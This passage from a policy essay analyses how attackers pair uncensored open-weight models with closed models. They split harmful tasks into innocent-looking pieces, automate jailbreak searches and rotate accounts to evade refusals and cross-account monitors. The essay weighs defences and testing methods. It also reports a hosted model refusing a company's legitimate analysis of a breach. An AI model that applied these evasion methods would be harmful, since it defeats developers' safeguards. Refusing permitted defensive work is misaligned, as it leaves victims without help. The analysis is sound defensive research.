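where *B* is the average number of innocent requests that the developer is willing to refuse and *D* is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack. The developer can keep *D* down by blocking only one essential piece of each task, and choosing the piece that the fewest ordinary users want. But if the rival can come back with another new account, a one-in-three chance of refusal becomes one in nine after two attempts.

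Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, including one that did nothing, using 91 programming tasks that closed models refused to do whole. An uncensored Qwen model couldn't do the tasks alone, but it could split them into pieces that a closed model would answer. The researchers added 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They set limits of 1% on refusals of those harmless requests and 0.5% on refusals of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task the defences hadn't seen before, every defence that stayed within both limits let through at least 99% of attacks at the first attempt and all of them by the second. One defence had perfect information about which piece each request was for, but it still had to refuse over a fifth of the harmless requests to stop every attack.

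The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among coding and web conversations that were mostly unrelated to security puzzles. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, several monitors could easily tell requests for the pieces from unrelated traffic, with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99, but did little better than chance at telling an attacker's request for a piece from an innocent user's request for the same piece. A monitor that works across accounts may therefore be good at finding people who do a certain kind of work but much worse at finding the attackers among them. Brown and colleagues' false-alarm rates could greatly understate how often security professionals would be wrongly flagged.

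Sun and colleagues invented their tasks and traffic. Their result depends on attackers having accounts that share no payment details, timing or other clues, but they don't measure how easily real attackers can obtain such accounts. When ordinary users returned through familiar accounts and attackers used new ones, refusing newcomers stopped every attack limited to one attempt and blocked only 0.8% of harmless requests. Even then, attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. The developer needs to make it hard to get new accounts and to try repeatedly.

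### Identity checks, vetted access and limits on use

Checking customers' identities is the obvious way to do that. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers could build on the rules that require banks to know who their customers are, since an attacker who needs a new payment method for each account may run into those rules. Identity checks make all the other measures more useful, because bans last longer and users' records are more complete. But the checks can't reveal that two identified people are sharing their answers, or that a reseller is passing on questions for strangers. They also exclude people without the right documents or payment cards, and require everyone else to identify themselves to the company before asking about an illness or a legal problem. Sun and colleagues mention credentials that would prove something about a user while protecting their privacy, but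 didn't test them.

Vetted access means reserving sensitive help for people who have shown that they need it for their work. If 1,000 people a day asked a closed model for a certain kind of security help and ten were attackers, refusing everyone would turn away 990 legitimate users. If 900 of those users had already proved where they work and received vetted access, refusing everyone else would turn away only 90. Those 90 would include students, hobbyists and people at small firms, who may find it hardest to qualify. Attackers would also have a reason to steal vetted accounts.

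Restricting specialised help to verified users could work well against jailbreaks, which ask for that help openly, and against decomposition attacks whose pieces are themselves specialised. It does nothing when the pieces are ordinary questions, because a developer can't practically verify everyone who asks them.

Rate limits mostly hinder attacks that need many requests. A limit of 100 questions a day would stretch an overnight search for a jailbreak to months. Collecting the 5,000 answers that Kaunismaa and colleagues used for training would take 50 days, though some of their tasks needed only about 500 answers, which would take five. The limit would not stop a decomposition attack that asks a dozen questions, or an attacker model trained well enough to succeed in one or two attempts. It would also restrict many programmers and businesses, who send far more than 100 requests on an ordinary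 day.

Bans have stopped at least one serious attack that used decomposition. Brown and colleagues describe a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude against thirty targets. An orchestrator outside Claude split the campaign into small tasks that looked like routine security work. Anthropic recognised the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, and banned the accounts. The orchestrator may have been ordinary software rather than an uncensored model, but Anthropic would have faced much the same problem either way.

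If the attackers had sent half of those tasks to another company's model, each developer would have had only half the evidence. Sharing information, which the US agencies recommend as a defence against copying, could help. Companies could share details of banned accounts fairly easily, though one company's false alarm might then shut a person out of every service. Recognising a task divided between companies would require sharing much more, because they would have to compare their customers' requests, including those from the great majority who had done nothing wrong.

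## Should closed-model safeguards assume an attacker with an uncensored model?

A developer testing a safeguard has to decide what tools to assume an attacker has. If the developer assumes only a person typing into a chat window, the test may miss attacks that an uncensored model makes possible. But preparing for a better-equipped attacker may mean blocking more legitimate work. The argument for assuming that attackers have an uncensored model has four premises.

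1. Anyone who wants a capable uncensored model can get one.
2. Having one makes some attacks on closed models cheaper or more successful.
3. The closed model still gives the attacker something that the uncensored model can't.
4. Preparing for this attacker does enough good to justify the cost.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false. The claims about what the closed model adds and whether preparation is worthwhile are the easiest to dispute.

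### Finding a helper

Most uncensored models in circulation are small enough to run at home, and small models have mostly been poor orchestrators. An attacker who wants a better orchestrator has to rent data-centre hardware and know how to use it. That would deter many people, but probably not someone prepared to spend weeks on an attack. Jailbreaking can be done with a smaller model. Feng and colleagues trained an effective attacker model with only 7 billion weights.

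The helper may not have to be uncensored, since some models that still had their refusal training also wrote effective jailbreaks. If ordinary open-weight models are enough, attackers have even more helpers to choose from. They need a model that will help with the attack and leave no record for a developer to inspect. Privacy matters most in a decomposition attack, because an attacker who used another closed model as the orchestrator would reveal the whole task to that model's developer.

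### When the uncensored model can do the harm itself

The most serious challenge to the argument is the replacement objection. If an attacker's own model can do the whole job, the attacker doesn't need the closed model, so its safeguards prevent nothing. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so on this view a safeguard restricts access to abilities that everyone will soon have anyway.

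This assumption applies to some tasks and not others. As uncensored models get closer to closed models in capability, they write better jailbreaks and questions, so an attacker gets more out of the closed model. But the attacker also needs the closed model for fewer tasks.

A simple calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose the uncensored model can do a share *u* of some set of harmful tasks alone, and the closed model could do a larger share *c*, which includes all the same tasks. By attacking the closed model, the attacker manages a fraction *e* of the tasks in between. The closed model then adds

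uplift = *e* × (*c* − *u*).

Suppose also that *c* is 80% and that *e* equals *u*, so a model that can do more alone also gets more out of the closed model.

| Uncensored model alone (*u*) | Further tasks the closed model could do | Uplift from the attack | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 7 points | 17% |
| 40% | 40% | 16 points | 56% |
| 70% | 10% | 7 points | 77% |

The attacker in the bottom row is far more dangerous than the one in the top row, but perfect safeguards on the closed model would prevent only 7 points of harm in either case. They would prevent the most harm in the middle row. But the closed model may also improve. If *c* rose to 95% and *u* to 55%, the gap would still be 40 points, but the uplift would grow from 16 points to 22. Safeguards can become more important even as open-weight models improve, as long as closed models keep their lead.

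Real models won't follow this formula closely. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B did equally well on their own at the tasks with real software flaws, but only Gemma did better with GPT-5.5's help. The calculation also counts every task equally, even though the few tasks that only the closed model can do may include the most harmful ones.

### Fraud, hacking and biology

The objection that attackers could simply use the uncensored model instead of the closed one is mostly right about fraud. Scam calls and messages need fluent, persuasive language, which an uncensored model can already supply. A closed model might be faster or easier to connect to other software, and its refusals may deter people who would never install a model themselves. But a developer would learn little about fraud from a test that uses both models, because the fraudster hardly needs the closed one.

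The objection is much weaker for hacking. Closed models are still much better than open-weight models at turning known flaws into working attacks, and a hacker can often test each piece of a closed model's answer by running it. A bad answer wastes only a few minutes, so an orchestrator can keep consulting the closed model until something works.

Delaying attackers by a few months also helps more in hacking than in most other areas, because once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, a better model can't help anyone exploit it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". Safeguards can prolong this window, but only if defenders can use the best models during it. OpenAI therefore wants governments and developers to give defenders access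 to advanced AI. A developer that blocked security work for everyone, including defenders, would lose much of the benefit of the delay.

In biology, an attacker usually can't check an answer by running it. A mistake may show up only after weeks in a laboratory, if at all. OpenAI's safeguards reflect this. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, OpenAI expects an attacker to need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps", so it worries less about one answer getting past one layer of safeguards. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to obstruct the attacker enough to stop the whole effort.

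An uncensored model might reduce that friction, since it can rephrase a refused question for hours and might solve some of the problems itself. It can't stop the developer from banning the account, and it has no information about what went wrong in the laboratory unless the attacker notices and describes it. In the one biology experiment that gave the orchestrator supporting software, the closed model added only about 8 points out of 100.

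Likely uplift is therefore a weaker reason for caution in biology than in hacking, but the possible harm is greater. A one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people means as many expected deaths as certainly contributing to one that kills a thousand. Experiments with 40 requests can't measure chances that small, so a developer has to rely partly on judgement.

### Common attackers and capable ones

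Known attackers have mostly used simple methods, either asking a chatbot harmless-looking questions themselves or using an uncensored model instead of a closed one. A developer with limited staff might prevent more harm by catching these people sooner than by preparing for attackers who use an uncensored model to get past a closed model's safeguards, which nobody has documented.

Known cases are a biased sample, however, because simple methods are easier to catch. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 attackers use simple methods and a developer catches 60% of them, while the other 50 get help from an uncensored model and the developer catches 5%. The developer would catch 570 attackers using simple methods and two or three using an uncensored model. Assisted attackers would be less than half a per cent of the known cases but 5% of the total. This shows how assisted attackers could go unnoticed, but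 it is no evidence that they exist, and the same reasoning could justify preparing for almost any attacker who leaves no trace.

Bengio and colleagues call this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to harm.

Security engineers traditionally design for a capable adversary. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Designers who follow this principle assume the enemy has the plans, without waiting for proof of a theft. Assuming that an attacker has an uncensored model is much easier to justify than assuming an enemy has stolen a cipher machine, since anyone can download such a model.

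Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason to test safeguards against an attacker with an uncensored model. It is a weaker reason to block every question such an attacker might ask, because a strong cipher barely inconveniences honest users, while a strict AI safeguard turns some of them away.

### What it costs to prepare

A developer could reasonably pay to test its safeguards against an attacker with an uncensored model, then decide not to block one of the attacks it found. The burden of blocking falls mainly on users, and the developer may judge that stopping that attack would turn away too many legitimate ones.

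Figures published by OpenAI suggest how stricter blocking affects harmless requests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Astra with a mixture of harmful and harmless biology requests. The share of harmful requests refused rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, while the share of harmless ones allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. If a service received 1,000 such harmless requests for every harmful one, the change would refuse about 220 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one stopped. That number would be lower if most users never asked about biology or related subjects.

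Safeguards can block defenders as well as attackers. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an open letter by the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026), gives an example from July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked a commercially hosted model to analyse the records of the attack, but the model refused on safety grounds. The company then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so it also didn't have to send the attacker's data or its own credentials to anyone else.

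Ng takes the episode as evidence that open-weight models make defence easier and that the guardrails on closed models can hinder it. The refusal is good evidence for this. The break-in is much weaker evidence against the safeguards that customers face, because OpenAI was running the attacking models with reduced safeguards. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public services at the time would have prevented the attack. Ng also doesn't say that anyone had removed GLM-5.2's refusals, so the case shows the value of an open-weight model but not necessarily of an uncensored one.

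Vetted access could reduce such refusals. In OpenAI's tests of legitimate security work, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack under its standard safeguards, and 92% with the permissions OpenAI gives approved defenders. But a victim that hasn't already qualified would have to apply during an emergency and still have to send its records to an outside company.

Some useful measures require less extra effort than they seem to. Developers already investigate accounts and check some customers' identities to stop rivals from copying their models, and the same work can also help expose a decomposition attack.

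### The attackers that developers describe

OpenAI comes close to describing an attacker with an uncensored model. Its Astra system card warns that "a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". The threats it lists include "reusable jailbreaks, fragmented workflows, repeated attempts" and the takeover of trusted users' accounts. A fragmented workflow is much the same as a decomposition attack.

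OpenAI doesn't say in the system card whether one of the attacker's tools might be an open-weight model running on a private computer. The card is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI withholds details that could help attackers, so it may have considered this possibility without publishing it. OpenAI's earlier announcement about Astra refers to "malicious actors" but doesn't specify what models they have either.

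OpenAI considers both well-funded groups and smaller operations when it comes to hacking, but for biology it describes attackers by their skill. The lower of its two main danger levels for biology concerns a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and the higher one an expert pursuing a new pathogen. An uncensored model blurs this distinction, because a novice who uses one to explain a closed model's answers and suggest follow-up questions may get as much out of the closed model as a more knowledgeable person would. The novice would still lack laboratory experience.

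OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, is more specific about the attacker's tools. A model reaches the framework's middle level for chemical and biological threats if it gives novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". That baseline excludes modern AI, so it leaves out any help an attacker could already get from a current uncensored model.

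In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which has a section on protecting released models "against misuse and misalignment at scale". In a summary by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the attackers are users who deliberately try to make a model cause harm. OpenAI tests its leading models with an automated attack system before release, and has outsiders test the most capable ones. After release, AI agents and human investigators look for misuse and can combine evidence from several accounts. These investigations could catch someone using an uncensored model to help with an attack, even if OpenAI never had that attacker in mind.

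In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a high level of dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Whether a safeguard is sufficient depends on what the attacker has. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and could use the revision to specify what it assumes an attacker has. It is also developing safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concentrates on keeping models under control during training rather than on attacks by customers.

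Anthropic's research shows fairly clearly which attackers it has considered. Sharma and colleagues designed their classifiers with beginners in mind, and the company's researchers also helped to test what an attacker gains by training an uncensored model on Claude's answers. Toh and Jain describe the main safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having the same basic form, in which the developer strengthens security and tightens controls on a model's use once the model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Such a threshold determines when a developer should strengthen its safeguards, but how strong they need to be depends on a separate assumption about the attacker.

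Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If the three companies followed this pattern, they did consider a beginner's needs when they looked at biology that year.

OpenAI already tests jailbreaks using attackers with advantages that no outsider has. Its attacker models and testers could often read Astra's private reasoning and the policies its safeguards enforce. In one part of this testing, running Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours (about 23 years) on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, not counting the computing for the attackers. An outsider would have to buy that much of Astra's time from OpenAI, which would see every request.

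The automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks on software, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private testing companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. A downloaded uncensored model is unlikely to be better at jailbreaking Astra than OpenAI's attackers. But resistance to jailbreaks doesn't stop decomposition attacks, which need a separate test.

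### Testing both models together

Such a test should use several uncensored models, because orchestrators differ so much in what they can do with a closed model's help. The models would need good supporting software, and those that write jailbreaks would need training, because training improves an attacker much more than removing its refusals does. OpenAI already tests whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks by using one attacker whose messages it kept out of the training data. An uncensored model from outside the company could serve the same purpose.

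The results are useful only if the developer also tests each model separately. Here are some invented scores for 100 harmful tasks.

| What the attacker has | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tools, without AI | 10 |
| Closed model with its safeguards | 15 |
| Uncensored model with supporting software | 40 |
| Both of these models | 55 |
| Closed model without its safeguards | 80 |

A developer that tested only its own guarded model would find that it added 5 tasks to what people could do without AI. An attacker who combines that model with an uncensored one gains 45 tasks. The uncensored model alone provides 30 of these, which the closed model's developer can't prevent, and the guarded model adds the other 15. The safeguards haven't failed, though, because they still keep at least 25 tasks out of the attacker's reach.

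Each set-up should get the same number of attempts, and the closed model should run with its developer's real safeguards and no added prompt. Developers could record how many questions and accounts each success took, and whether their monitoring detected the attack. An attack that lets someone complete 15 more tasks after three questions is more urgent than one that takes a thousand questions to do the same.

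How dangerous a closed model looks also depends on the baseline. The unguarded closed model in the table adds 70 tasks to what ordinary tools allow, but only 40 to what the uncensored model allows. If every developer used the uncensored model as the baseline, each could cite the others' models as proof that its own made little difference, even as attackers became more capable every year. OpenAI's 2021 baseline avoids this problem, because better open-weight models don't make a closed one look less dangerous. A fixed baseline is better for deciding how dangerous a model is, while comparison with the latest uncensored models is better for deciding which safeguards still prevent anything.

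New models come out often, so test results go out of date. When OpenAI decides that a model's risks are acceptable, it records "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The release of a much better open-weight model would be a sensible condition to include. Uncensored versions usually appear within days, so a developer would need to have the tests ready and only swap in the new model as the orchestrator.

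Repeating every safeguard test after each open-weight release would be expensive. A developer could instead retest only when a new model beats the last orchestrator it used (the model directing the test attacks) by a set margin on public benchmarks. That rule would miss some good orchestrators, but occasionally testing with other popular models would reduce the risk.

Retesting could also lead a developer to relax its safeguards. If ordinary uncensored models can now do a certain task as well as the closed model, refusing to help with it may mostly frustrate students and researchers. The developer would need to be sure that its own model wasn't faster, cheaper or more reliable in a way that mattered to attackers.

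### Limits on releasing weights

Governments could also try to limit the capability of the models that attackers can use by restricting the release of open-weight models. Toh and Jain propose three levels of access. Models for learning would be widely available, models for research and development might require registration, and the most powerful would be available only under supervision, without public weights. A regulator would judge each model by its capability, its autonomy, the harm possible in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The most worrying of these factors would determine the model's access level.

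Because people can alter published weights, Toh and Jain would also consider whether a model's safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning. The tampering experiments suggest that few, if any, current models would pass this test. A regulator that required models to pass would come close to banning capable open-weight models. Without that requirement, it would have to accept that people will make uncensored versions.

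The US government took a more permissive position in 2024. According to Toh and Jain, its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act as models improved. Most of the experiments that combine open-weight and closed models came later. Such combined testing is the kind of monitoring the NTIA called for, but the results don't by themselves overturn its conclusion, because they measure what attackers could do and not the benefits people would lose if open weights were restricted.

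Open-weight models have considerable benefits. They let researchers examine a system directly, companies keep private data on their own machines, and people adapt models to languages that large developers neglect. Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that most countries lack the hardware to train leading models. Only 39 countries have public cloud computing regions, and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Restricting open-weight models would leave countries without this hardware more dependent on a few foreign companies.

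Gomes also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would move AI use to places that authorities can't see. Gomes cites a US case against smugglers who shipped at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around rules, but neither involved a restriction on releasing weights. For uncensored models, the loss of oversight would be small, because authorities already can't see a model running on a private computer.

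Gomes would instead build some of the controls into hardware. Chips could prove what kind of work they were doing, and systems without this proof would get limited computing power. This might help a government notice someone training or running a large model. It would do much less to control abliteration, which takes very little computing, or the millions of ordinary chips already in use. Gomes acknowledges the problem of older hardware and the need to protect civil liberties.

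Ng opposes limits on release more strongly. He thinks models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but would put more effort into holding people responsible for how they use AI. He compares AI to a hammer, which can be made only so safe. He also accuses makers of closed models of stoking fear to hamper their open-weight competitors. According to Toh and Jain, Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping the most capable models closed, while Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face favour openness. Companies on both sides would profit from the policy they prefer, which is a reason to give their arguments some scrutiny but doesn't make them wrong.

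Experiments with two models don't settle who is responsible, because the attacker in those experiments needed the uncensored model to hide the purpose of the questions and the closed model to supply the skill. A government could reduce the danger by restricting either, but restricting the closed model would deprive many ordinary customers of a useful service.

Limits on release would also come too late for the models already in circulation. They could only slow the improvement of future helpers, and only if the main publishers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, cooperated. However, before releasing the weights, a publisher could test its model as an orchestrator with closed models available to any customer. If the combination proved unexpectedly dangerous, the publisher could warn the closed models' developers while it was still able to delay the release.
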